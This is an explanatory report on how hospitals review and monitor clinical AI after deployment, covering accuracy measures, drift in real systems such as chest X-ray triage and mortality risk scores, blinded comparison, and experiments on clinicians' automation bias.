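# Human review of clinical AI after validation: blinded comparison, drift monitoring and cost

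## Clinical AI after go-live and the forms of human review

Clinical AI is software that uses machine learning to produce an output about a patient, such as a diagnosis, a risk score, or a triage or prescription decision. Before routine use, developers and hospitals validate a system by testing whether it performs well enough for its purpose, patients and setting. Go-live is when the system's outputs begin to affect patient care. In human review after go-live, clinicians keep checking some or all of those outputs even though the system has passed validation.

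Clinical AI can be used with a clinician reviewing every output, or autonomously, meaning that some outputs take effect without a clinician reviewing them first. At Kettering General Hospital in England, a clinician still looks at adult chest X-rays that the software classifies as normal. The hospital's trust has put 62,661 chest X-rays through an AI tool since November 2024, and according to Sakshi's *క్యాన్సర్ను ముందే పసిగడుతున్న ఏఐ!*, an article in Telugu, it insists that clinicians examine every film and make the final decision themselves. At a hospital that uses ChestLink, made by the company Oxipit, a normal film may never be seen by a radiologist. Sectra's *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*, the product's page in an online marketplace for imaging software, describes normal studies as "reported and signed off automatically, without a radiologist read". In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara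 announced European certification for a similar arrangement in breast screening.

Radiologists disagree about whether AI should read chest X-rays alone. In an informal poll described in RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays*, 68.4% of respondents sided with the radiologist Warren Gefter, who holds that current models are not accurate or reliable enough to do so. The other 31.6% sided with Saurabh Jha, who argues that the chest X-ray no longer serves for diagnosis and that reading one no longer requires a medical degree. Patients, equipment and medical practice change after go-live, and a system's accuracy can change with them, so neither position settles what to do about a system that passed its tests last year.

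### The systems concerned

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a category or a score. ChestLink and Vara's software are image classifiers, and they are the easiest systems to check because a radiologist can look at the same picture and answer the same question.

A risk score uses a patient's records and measurements to estimate the probability of an event, such as sepsis within the next few hours. The outcome becomes known later, and by then treatment prompted by the score may have changed it.

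A language-model agent uses a text-generating model to work through several steps, such as questioning a patient, reading the record and proposing a diagnosis. It can make errors other than choosing the wrong category. In an interview with RSNA, Stanford thoracic radiologist Eun Kyoung Hong estimated that 15–20% of machine-written X-ray reports contain invented or unsupported statements, such as a reference to an earlier scan that never took place. Other faults show up only when cases are compared. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) tested language models for gender bias in emergency triage, using counterfactual tests that compare a model's answers when the patient's gender changes. Models that would have been recommended for use based on ordinary accuracy benchmarks had the most one-sided bias.

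### The steps before go-live

ITU's *Clinical evaluation of AI for health* (2023), written with the World Health Organization, describes the usual sequence of tests. Developers first test the model on data held back from its development. They then do external validation, which tests it on independent data, commonly from other hospitals. A reader study may follow, in which clinicians do the task with and without the tool. The last step is a clinical study of the whole system within the care pathway, because good performance on stored data may not carry over to a working clinic. Vendors sometimes add a local test. Oxipit, for example, begins a ChestLink deployment by running the software on the customer's own past X-rays and reports, which may go back a couple of years.

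Many hospitals now run a silent trial between testing an AI system on stored data and using it in care. The system runs on current patients in the intended setting, but its outputs do not affect their care. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) also list the names silent evaluation and shadow trial. *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a 12-month silent trial at five NHS hospital sites. The software processed 63,083 adult chest X-rays and classified 12,422 of them, about 20%, as normal. Researchers could then compare its answers with the radiologists' reports.

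Few systems have gone through the whole sequence in public. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 11 studies of software that sorts normal chest X-rays on its own. Only two ran prospectively on a live stream of patients, and only one of those, from the reviewers' own group, was a large study under real-world conditions. The reviewers conclude that such systems are ready for clinical practice, which is a strong conclusion to draw from so little prospective evidence.

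There is even less evidence from after go-live. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) searched four databases up to February 2026 for empirical work on clinical AI after its development. It included 18 studies or reports, and only some of them monitored a live system. Meanwhile, regulators and vendors have acted ahead of the guidance. In March 2023 ITU still described autonomous clinical AI as "quite a way off", even though ChestLink had obtained its CE mark, which allows sale in Europe, a year earlier.

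### Measures of accuracy

In a Danish study by Plesner and colleagues, whose counts Vasilev and colleagues reprint, the ChestLink software sorted 1,529 chest X-rays into those it classified as normal with high confidence and all the rest. A panel of radiologists provided the reference standard, meaning the best available evidence of the right answer.

| | Panel: abnormal | Panel: normal | Total |
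|---|---|---|---|
| AI: not confidently normal | 1,090 | 309 | 1,399 |
| AI: normal | 10 | 120 | 130 |
| Total | 1,100 | 429 | 1,529 |

Sensitivity is the share of abnormal films that the software calls abnormal, here 1,090 of 1,100, or 99.1%. Specificity is the share of normal films that it calls normal, here 120 of 429, or 28.0%. Both are shares of films with the same true status, while the predictive values are shares of films with the same software result. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of films called abnormal that really are abnormal, here 1,090 of 1,399, or 77.9%. Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of films called normal that really are normal, here 120 of 130, or 92.3%.

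NPV is the figure that matters for a patient whose X-ray nobody will look at again, and it depends heavily on the proportion of films that are abnormal. In the Danish sample, 72% were. If the software had the same sensitivity and specificity at a clinic where only 20% were abnormal, it would clear about 224 normal films and 2 abnormal ones out of 1,000, for an NPV of 99.2%. The PPV would drop to about 26%.

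A poor system can also have a high NPV. One Indian study in the same review covered 1,012,851 films, of which about 3,000 were abnormal. By the reviewers' reconstruction of the counts, the software missed 1,011 of the abnormal films, about a third, but still had an NPV of 99.9% because almost all the films were normal.

The miss rate that Storey and colleagues report depends on which films are counted. They give the software's sensitivity as 97%, its specificity as 35%, its PPV as 57% and its NPV as 94%. This NPV means that radiologists had reported abnormalities in roughly 750 of the 12,422 films that the software called normal. Experts who reviewed the discrepant cases excluded 412 as labelling errors by language-processing software and found 31 clinically significant misses. The paper puts the miss rate at 0.05%, which is 31 out of all 63,083 films. Only the films that the software called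 normal could have gone unread, and among those the rate is 0.25%, or one in 400.

Calibration applies to systems that output probabilities. A risk score is well calibrated if, for example, about 20 in 100 patients given a 20% risk later have the event. A score can rank patients in the right order and still be badly calibrated, for instance if it reports twice each patient's true risk. A hospital that treats everyone who scores above 15% would then treat many people whose true risk is below 15%.

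### Forms of review, from most effort to least

Sign-off is the most demanding form of review. A clinician who can see the output approves it before it takes effect, as at Kettering. A hospital can restrict sign-off to the dangerous cases. *EQUITRIAGE*, for example, proposes mandatory clinician confirmation for the two most urgent triage levels. "Human in the loop" usually refers to something like this. In *Human in the loop artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Olawade, Plabon and colleagues (2026) use the phrase for human judgment at critical decision points, where clinicians can validate, refine or override what the software recommends. This definition does not specify how many cases clinicians review.

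In later review of every case, the output takes effect immediately and a clinician checks it hours or days afterwards. Nobody has to wait for the review, but it takes just as much work, and a reviewer who finds an error has to undo it, perhaps by calling the patient back. Published descriptions often fail to distinguish this from sign-off or from no review. *Defining and Categorising Human-AI Interactions in Clinical Trials* (2026) describes a trial whose public record does not make clear whether a health professional read the letters before they were sent.

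In a sampled audit, clinicians review a selected share of cases to estimate the error rate across all cases, and no human reviews the rest.

When review is limited to flagged cases, software selects the cases that people check. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) gives each diagnosis by a language-model agent a reliability score. Diagnoses that clear a threshold, fixed in advance on separate data, go through automatically, and the others go to a clinician. The researchers judge the method by the largest share of diagnoses it can accept while keeping their accuracy at or above a target. The flags can also come from a separate system. Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* describes a second set of models that checks the output of a brain-bleed detector. On more than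 2,900 CT scans, these models missed a wrong output in 4% of cases.

*The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials* describes a test in which software classified 1,597 possible medical events from the DELIVER trial and referred only the uncertain ones to people. Manual effort fell by 84%, and accuracy was 91%.

In the last form, no one reviews individual cases. ChestLink and Vara's autonomous triage work this way for the images they clear, though Vara says monitoring software tracks each site and returns the site to full reading by radiologists if the signals go outside set limits.

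This ranking by effort is only approximate. The software in the NHS silent trial classified 80% of films as abnormal, so a hospital that reviewed only flagged cases would still read four films in five. Auditing 2% of films would take far less work.

### Correcting the case and measuring the system

Clinicians review outputs to correct errors in the current case before they harm the patient, or to learn how often the system is wrong. A form of review that works well for one purpose can be nearly useless for the other.

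Suppose a hospital put the NHS trial's software into autonomous use and audited 5% of the films it cleared. Over a year like the one in the trial, the audit would cover about 620 films, including one or two of the 31 significant misses. It would help those one or two patients, but the other 29 or so would not benefit directly because nobody would review their films. The hospital would also get an estimate of the miss rate, but it would be rough because the sample is small.

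Sign-off can catch an error in any case, but the number of overrides depends on the clinicians' attention as much as on the software's mistakes. Because of automation bias, people tend to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, so a low override rate could reflect either an excellent system or a tired reader. When people review only flagged cases, they never see the errors that the software makes with confidence, so those errors are not counted.

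In German breast screening, human review served both purposes, correcting the AI's errors and helping to measure them. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covers 461,818 examinations. In the group read with AI support, the software tagged 154,891 examinations as normal. Radiologists still sent 8,032 of these to a consensus conference, recalled 1,905 women and found 20 cancers that the software had missed, or one known miss in about 7,700 examinations tagged as normal.

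In the control group, read without AI support, the software tagged 107,164 examinations as normal, and radiologists found 25 cancers among them, one in about 4,300. The difference between 20 and 25 cancers does not establish that the visible tag made readers overlook cancers, because both counts are small and the study reports a bias in reading behaviour that left more normal-tagged examinations in the AI group. Neither count includes cancers that the software and the radiologists both missed.

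### Blinded human triangulation

Measuring the system therefore requires a human judgment that the software has not influenced, and a way to decide which is right when the two differ. Blinded human triangulation compares the AI's output with the judgment of a blinded clinician, who has assessed the case without seeing that output, and with a third source, such as an adjudicator, a biopsy or later follow-up.

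The phrase has no established use. Single searches of the web, PubMed (the main index of biomedical papers) and preprints found no instance of it, though they could have missed one. Similar practices are well known under other names.

Independent double reading is the closest thing to blinded comparison in routine care. The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* notes that screening programmes across Europe read every mammogram twice. When the readings are independent, neither reader relies on the other's answer, and a further reader or a conference settles disagreements. One of the two readers can be software. In October 2025, Vara received a certificate for its AI to act as an independent second reader.

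Masked adjudication comes from research. In drug trials, a committee that does not know which treatment a patient received decides whether an event such as a heart attack occurred. The Danish ChestLink study used a similar design. Two thoracic radiologists classified the X-rays, and a third settled their disagreements. None of the three knew the AI's results, according to AuntMinnie, a radiology news site.

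That study also shows why the third source matters. The researchers compared the software with both the radiologists' reports and the panel, and the software's sensitivity was nearly 27 percent higher than that of the reports (Diagnostic Imaging, *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*). If they had treated the reports as the truth, many of the software's correct findings would have counted as false alarms.

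*Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* used a weaker form of blinding, in which cardiologists corrected initial measurements of heart function without knowing whether AI or a sonographer had made them. They made substantial changes to 16.8% of the AI's assessments and 27.2% of the sonographers'. The concealment worked well. When asked to guess the source, cardiologists were right 32.3% of the time, wrong 24.2% of the time and unsure in the remaining cases. Hiding the source removes any prejudice for or against machines, but the cardiologists could still rely on the initial measurements, so the trial does not count as blinded review in the sense used here.

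Without blinding, the comparison becomes partly circular. In *Mobile AI-Assisted Oral Lesion Triage for Community Oral Cancer Screening*, expert reviewers knew the AI's outputs when they set the reference standard. They found four high-risk lesions that the software had missed, so they were not simply copying it, but the researchers acknowledge a risk of incorporation bias, in which the AI's output influences the standard used to evaluate it.

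All of these methods have the most difficulty catching errors in cases where everyone agrees. Double reading sends disagreements to a third reader, but an image that both readers clear normally gets no third reading, and nobody orders a biopsy. If the software and the clinician make the same error, only an additional blinded reading or the patient's later history will reveal it.

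## How a validated system loses accuracy

A validation result depends on the patients, machines and working habits of the place where researchers tested the model, as well as on the model itself. Drift is a change over time in the data a system receives, or in how those data relate to the right answer. It can lower accuracy even if nobody has changed the software, but it doesn't always. El Arab and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kore and colleagues in which the incoming data changed in clinically meaningful ways but overall performance did not obviously fall.

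For risk scores, researchers usually track calibration and discrimination. Discrimination is how well a score ranks patients who will have the event above those who won't. It is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC or AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who has the event scores higher than a randomly chosen patient who does not. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Drift often worsens calibration while barely changing the AUROC.

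### A different patient mix

Sensitivity and specificity are averages over the patients tested. Suppose some software detects large tumours well but often misses small ones. If a new screening campaign brings in a larger share of patients with small tumours, the software's sensitivity falls, even though it detects tumours of each size as well as before.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a widely used sepsis algorithm began to produce more alerts, which probably disrupted care. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* that the algorithm may have become less reliable because hospital patients were sicker and more of them were dying. El Arab and colleagues reviewed studies that also linked harmful shifts to patients' ages, the type of hospital and the route of admission.

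### A change in how common the disease is

A test's sensitivity and specificity can both stay at 90% while the prevalence (the share of patients with the disease) falls from 10% to 2%.

| Per 1,000 patients | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased, flagged | 90 | 18 |
| Diseased, missed | 10 | 2 |
| Healthy, flagged | 90 | 98 |
| Healthy, cleared | 810 | 882 |
| PPV | 50% | 15.5% |
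| NPV | 98.8% | 99.8% |

At 10% prevalence, half of the flagged patients have the disease. At 2%, only 18 of 116 do, and staff who follow up the flags will feel that the system has become much worse. For software that clears patients without review, a rise in prevalence is more dangerous than a fall. A rise from 2% to 10% would increase the number of diseased patients per 1,000 cleared from about 2 to about 12.

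Kolla and colleagues measured a change of this kind in the Care Assessment Needs score, which the US Veterans Health Administration (VA) uses for more than 5 million veterans in primary care. The score estimates the probability of hospital admission or death within 90 days. The model is a logistic regression, a statistical formula with a fixed weight for each input. Its developers trained it on 2016 records, and the VA began using it in January 2019. The researchers applied the original weights to each year's records from 2016 to 2020, covering 7.2 million veterans, and examined those in the top tenth of scores. PPV fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, which by their calculation meant 18,288 additional false positives. Sensitivity did not change notably.

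The fall in the outcome's frequency, from 3.8% to 3.0%, accounts for nearly all of this. The score is a percentile rank, so the top tenth always contains about 10% of veterans, even when fewer veterans are admitted or die. In 2016 that tenth included about 48% of the veterans who were later admitted or died. If it had included the same share in 2020, PPV would have been about 14.4%, almost exactly the observed value. The paper names demographic, laboratory and health-care-use variables as contributors to the drift, but retraining the model without them did not reduce the drift.

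The paper also associates the drift with the pandemic, but the dates fit this poorly. Most of the fall in frequency, from 3.9% to 3.1%, came between the December 2018 and December 2019 scores. The 90-day window for the later group ended in March 2020, when the pandemic had only just begun to disrupt American hospitals.

Among high-risk veterans who received palliative care, the share of false positives rose from 61% to 69%. A veteran who stays alive and out of hospital for 90 days counts as a false positive but may still have needed palliative care, so HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news service, goes too far in calling the increase a misallocation of resources.

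### New scanners, laboratories and records

An imaging model takes pixel values as input, and a different scanner can produce different values from the same body. El Arab and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Rohren and colleagues that linked variation in false positives to the scanner's manufacturer and to image artifacts. Sconfienza (2026), in *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention*, also points to new reconstruction techniques, the methods that turn a scanner's raw signals into a picture. He warns that small losses of specificity create a lot of work where disease is rare. In the 2% example above, a fall in specificity from 90% to 85% would raise false alarms from 98 to 147 per 1,000 patients.

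Sometimes images don't reach the right software. The Mayo Clinic has released 17 of its own radiology algorithms into clinical practice since 2019, and *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how they are monitored. The problems included changes to the rules that route each scan to an algorithm. Staff responded by rewriting routing rules, fixing technical faults and in some cases replacing a model.

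Systems that read patient records have the same weakness. *Evaluating Model Performance* (Zhou, Chen and Lipton, 2023) cites an analysis of an American intensive care dataset in which a change of record system in 2008 coincided with sudden drops in AUROC for models predicting death. Switching laboratories can cause similar trouble, because the new laboratory's assays may give different values for the same blood.

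Written notes change too. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* describes software that searches clinical notes for side effects of cancer immunotherapy. In a three-month silent trial of 884 notes in 2025, the software performed worse than it had on older notes. The researchers had expected the decline and attributed it to changes in case mix and in how clinicians write their notes. The software's severity grades matched human review in 62% of notes.

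### A changed link between signs and disease

In concept drift, the correct answer for the same inputs changes. For example, a better treatment can lower the risk of death associated with a given blood result. The definition of a correct answer can also change. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, a British paper from April 2026, lists diagnostic criteria and reporting standards among the things that change after a system goes live. If radiologists begin to report smaller nodules, an X-ray that was correctly called normal last year would count as a missed finding this year.

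*Domain Shifts in Machine Learning Based Covid-19 Diagnosis From Blood Tests* gives a possible example, a model that predicted deaths among COVID-19 patients in 2020. In one test, the researchers mixed patients from all months at random. In the other, they trained the model on patients up to October and tested it on those from November and December. The model did worse on the later patients. The comparison cannot separate a change in the disease or its treatment from a change in who fell ill.

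A clearer case comes from the University of Pennsylvania's cancer clinics, where since January 2019 an algorithm has estimated each outpatient's risk of dying within 180 days. If the risk is 10% or more, the system prompts the oncologist to consider discussing the patient's wishes for treatment and the end of life. The preprint *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic* (Parikh, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) covers 237,336 visits in 2019 and 2020. It uses an interrupted time series, which estimates how far a measure jumps after an event while allowing for the trend before it. The analysis leaves out March to May 2020 to give the stay-at-home orders time to take effect.

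Patients' ages, other illnesses and overall mortality were similar before and after the pandemic began, but they used care differently. More than a quarter of the later visits were remote, and the share with no preceding laboratory test rose from 17.7% to 24.1%. In the later period, the algorithm's average predicted risk was 1.5% for visits without a recent test and 14.0% for visits with one. A missing test had presumably been a fair sign before the pandemic that the patient was well, but in 2020 it could mean that a sick patient was staying at home.

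The algorithm flagged 35.0% of visits as high-risk before the pandemic and 28.2% in the later period. Its sensitivity fell from 58.8% to 42.3%. KFF Health News' *Health care AI, intended to save money* (January 2025) says the algorithm got seven percentage points worse at predicting who would die. The closest figure in the preprint is the 6.8-point fall in the share of visits flagged, which doesn't measure accuracy. Sensitivity fell by 16.5 points, more than twice as much.

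The later journal version, *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), confirms the sustained fall in flagged patients but reports no marked decline in calibration or overall discrimination. Both findings can be true because the average predicted risk dropped by 2.2 points, which was enough to push many patients below the 10% line but hardly changed their order. Scores also began to return to normal towards the end of 2020.

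A routine technical check uncovered the problem. Parikh told KFF Health News that the tool had failed hundreds of times to prompt conversations that might have spared some patients unnecessary chemotherapy. In the trial reported in *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*, the rate of such conversations among high-risk patients rose from 3.6% to 15.2% with the predictions and accompanying nudges. If each missed prompt lost that gain, every 100 missed prompts meant about 12 fewer conversations.

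### Updates and replaced language models

Vendors' updates often improve their products. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* follows a commercial product through repeated rounds of testing in Moscow and reports better diagnostic accuracy and more stable performance. During the same project, radiologists agreed with the software in 79.2% of 8,406 feedback responses.

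Retraining can also make a model worse. Akhil Vaid of the Icahn School of Medicine and colleagues simulated the use of prediction models on data from 130,000 intensive care admissions. According to HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* (2023), the specificity of a model that predicted death fell by 9 to 39 percent after retraining.

A product built on a language model can change more abruptly, because the company that runs the underlying model may replace it. There is very little evidence on how this affects clinical accuracy. El Arab and colleagues class the language-model studies in their review as safety tests before deployment, so none of them follows a live tool through such a change. A single run before the change and a single run after it could differ by chance, because these tools can vary without any update. Sandy Aronson told KFF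 Health News that when a team at Mass General Brigham tested an application that finds literature for genetic counsellors, asking the same question several times in a short period produced different results.

### Changes in how staff use the system

Staff change their behaviour because of a system's outputs, and this changes the data. Suppose a model warns that a patient is likely to die, doctors treat the patient early and the patient survives. The record now shows the warning signs followed by survival. A model retrained on such records will assign a lower risk to those signs. Other models that use the same records can also lose accuracy. I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that, in a simulation by Vaid and colleagues, models in use could impair both their own performance and that of other models.

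The same loop can make a useful model look bad. In the example, the warning counts as a false alarm because the patient lived. El Arab and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues showing that successful models can appear to worsen this way, and that accounting for the effect during monitoring can prevent harmful retraining. When a risk score prompts treatment, a falling PPV is therefore ambiguous until someone checks what clinicians did after each alert.

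### How often accuracy falls

The published evidence does not show how fast clinical AI loses accuracy in use. El Arab and colleagues screened 628 records and included 18 studies, few of which followed a live or nearly live system. Most of the 18 came from high-income countries, and radiology was overrepresented. The reviewers did not systematically search preprints, vendors' documents or regulators' databases, which may well contain evidence of commercial products losing accuracy. In a 2023 study, Schinkel and colleagues monitored one of the few systems followed in real time, and it stayed stable although its clinical setting changed.

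Researchers more often take a finished model and test it on later patients. Most of these models were not in use, so the tests show how accuracy changes over time but not how staff behaviour affects it. A model's ability to rank patients by risk tends to last. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* describes a model that researchers in Hong Kong trained separately on each year of data from 2008 to 2017. They tested every version on patients from 2018. The AUROC was 0.852 with the 2008 data and 0.878 with the 2017 data, so using data nine years older lowered it by less than 0.03. *Stage Migration, Treatment Patterns, and Machine Learning-Based Prediction of 12-Month Mortality* reports that a lung cancer model had an AUROC of 0.840 on later patients and kept its calibration across the COVID-19 period without adjustment.

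Calibration is less durable than discrimination. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* tested a model of severe tooth loss, frozen in 2016, on American survey data up to 2024. The AUROC fell only from 0.864 to 0.850, but the number of actual cases for every 100 predicted fell from about 101 in 2016 to 79 in 2024. On a different national survey, the same model predicted too few cases, with 135 occurring for every 100 predicted.

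*Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* reports a similar result in 152 later patients. The model's AUROC was 0.88, but its risk estimates were too high and too extreme. The researchers found no significant change in the patients or in how often thirst occurred. Overfitting, in which a model picks up chance patterns in its training data, also produces estimates that are too extreme, so the model may have had this fault from the start.

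Two models from one service can also change differently over time. In *Predicting completion and early dropout in routine-care internet-delivered cognitive behaviour therapy*, a model predicting who would finish an online therapy course kept its modest ability to rank patients in later years. The dropout model's probabilities became less accurate, ending up about as accurate as giving every patient the average rate.

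Some reports of stability rest on very few events. *Early prediction of anastomotic leakage within 24 h* concerns leaks from the bowel join after colorectal cancer surgery. The leak rate fell from 9.8% to 2.8%, and the researchers report that their model remained accurate and well calibrated. Only 7 of the 250 later patients had a leak, so detecting one more or one fewer leak would change the sensitivity by 14 percentage points.

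The choice of measure can also hide a decline. When the pandemic changed which patients had surgery, the models in *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* kept almost the same AUROC for predicting death, but the trade-off between precision (another name for PPV) and sensitivity got far worse.

### Whether a locked model needs further review

A locked model is one that nobody changes after validation. The argument for locking is that the same input will always produce the same output, so the validation result still holds. Locking prevents some harm by ruling out bad updates and the retraining loop that Vaid and colleagues simulated. The Hong Kong results suggest that an old model can also keep ranking patients well for years.

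The VA score is a good test of the argument because its weights never changed, so the same inputs always gave the same outputs. Kolla and colleagues found no significant drift between 2016 and 2018, which would have seemed strong support for leaving the model alone. The VA put the model into use in January 2019. For the scores of December 2019, PPV was 15.7%, down from about 18.4% a year earlier, meaning that a smaller share of flagged veterans were being admitted or dying. Rerunning the original validation on the 2016 records would have given the original result, so detecting the change required newer outcomes.

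Outcomes like these are easy to track because hospitals already record admissions and deaths. But a missed finding on an X-ray that software has cleared may not come to light for months or years, if ever. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that hospitals normally find reporting errors through discrepancy audits, which are no longer available once radiologists stop reporting the films. It suggests auditing a random sample of the cleared films instead.

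## What clinicians who sign off AI outputs catch and miss

When clinicians sign off every AI output, a hospital can calculate their approval rate with little extra work. A high rate is weak evidence that the software is right, because it depends on the clinicians' attention as well as the software's accuracy.

### What an approval rate measures

If a share e of outputs is wrong, and the reviewer corrects a share c of the wrong outputs and overturns a share w of the correct ones, the override rate is ec + (1 − e)w. All other outputs count as approved, so two hospitals can have the same approval rate and very different error rates.

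| Per 1,000 outputs | Accurate software, attentive reviewer | Inaccurate software, inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong outputs corrected | 15 | 15 |
| Correct outputs overturned | 5 | 5 |
| Approval rate | 98% | 98% |
| Errors left after review | 10 | 90 |

The last row adds the wrong outputs that the reviewer let through to the correct ones that the reviewer overturned. Patients at the second hospital face nine times as many errors, but the approval rate would not show this. The same caution applies to approval rates for AI prescription renewals in Utah. A hospital cannot calculate the error rate from overrides without knowing c and w, which sign-off records don't contain. Researchers can measure both by planting errors in cases whose right answers they know. A hospital can estimate them by having another clinician judge the same cases blind.

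Several ordinary factors probably keep c low. A radiologist who reads "normal" before looking at the film already has an answer in mind. Errors are also rare: in the NHS silent trial, the software made a clinically significant miss in about one of every 400 films it cleared, so a radiologist who signed off 50 cleared films a day would see one about every eight working days. Agreeing takes a click, while disagreeing means working out another answer and often writing down a reason, which is hard with a full list of patients waiting. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, reports that people defer to software more as its output becomes harder to check.

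### Experiments with planted errors

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known medical experiment on automation bias. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The product did not exist, and the researchers controlled which suggestions were wrong. Each suggestion was a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images, where 1 and 2 mean benign, 3 is intermediate, and 4 and 5 point to cancer. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

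*Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that readers rated correctly:

| Readers | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the AI suggested the wrong category. These figures do not carry over directly to a clinic. A validated product should be wrong less than 30% of the time, and it is unclear whether readers would then catch a larger or smaller share of its errors. They might catch a smaller share, because rare errors give them fewer chances to become suspicious. But a wrong category is not always a missed cancer, since a reader who chooses category 2 when the answer is 1 has still called the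 breast benign.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as automation bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with doctors training in breast imaging, counted an answer as biased if it matched the AI's wrong suggestion. Some of those doctors might have made the same mistake without the AI, so a fairer test would have the same people read the same cases with and without it.

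*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a test in which nine readers each read 20 brain-vessel scans twice, once with AI markings and once without. Some markings were false alarms, such as one on a harmless widening where one vessel branches from another. Inexperienced readers called the false-alarm cases unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI and 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers, the count fell from 18 to 14. It was 19 both times for very experienced readers, so the false markings don't seem to have swayed them. The study is small, with 30 readings per group, and it concerns false alarms, which a reader can inspect and dismiss. When the software misses a finding, nothing on the screen shows the reader where to look.

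Newer experiments use language models, which give reasons along with their answers. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that fluent, confident language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers gave the control group unmodified recommendations and put deliberate errors into the other group's recommendations for three of the six cases.

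Three physicians scored the answers for diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. The control group averaged 84.9% and the group given flawed advice averaged 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the control group and 76.1% in the other group. The 76.1% includes cases where that group received sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on those three cases, the physicians given flawed advice were right in about 62% of the cases where the advice was flawed.

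The trial had no group working without ChatGPT, so the gap combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of whatever help good advice would have given. A physician who ignored ChatGPT could score below the control group without any automation bias. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did include a baseline, and wrong AI advice lowered accuracy significantly below it. The article also says that correct advice made an accurate decision ten times more probable, but it presumably means the odds, because a probability can rise tenfold only if it starts at 10% or less.

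### Attempts to make reviewers more critical

Flawed advice still misled the physicians in Pakistan after their training, but the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether training helped. Explanations from the model are another possible safeguard, and *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* points out that they can help a physician verify a diagnosis. They can also make a wrong diagnosis more convincing. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in incorrect output.

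In the radiology society's press release on the mammography experiment (RSNA, 2023), Dratsch said his team wanted to find ways of presenting AI output that encourage critical engagement. A later randomized trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested one. In it, 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. The design partly resembles that of the Pakistani trial, but both groups received flawed advice. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a numerical rating and a traffic-light rating for each case, which the researchers derived from three language models of different families.

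The group with the traffic-light cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Telling reviewers where to look probably helps them, but the size of the benefit is uncertain and depends on the models that generate the cues. If those models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the physician sees a green light beside a wrong answer and has another reason to accept it.

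### Errors that reviewers did catch

Sign-off still catches some errors. By the estimate above, physicians in the Pakistani trial reached the right diagnosis in most of the cases where ChatGPT's advice was wrong. Not all of these were detected errors, because some physicians never saw the advice; NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. Very experienced readers in the mammography experiment rated nearly half the wrongly labelled images correctly. In German breast screening, radiologists found 20 cancers in examinations that the software had tagged as normal, which an autonomous system that cleared the same examinations would have missed.

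Evidence from routine care is harder to interpret. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial of PreA, a chatbot that assisted consultations with real patients. To check whether physicians simply adopted PreA's assessments, the researchers tested whether a classifier could distinguish the notes of physicians who had used it from the notes of those who had not. The classifier did little better than chance, and the notes did not differ significantly in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, test ordering or treatment plans.

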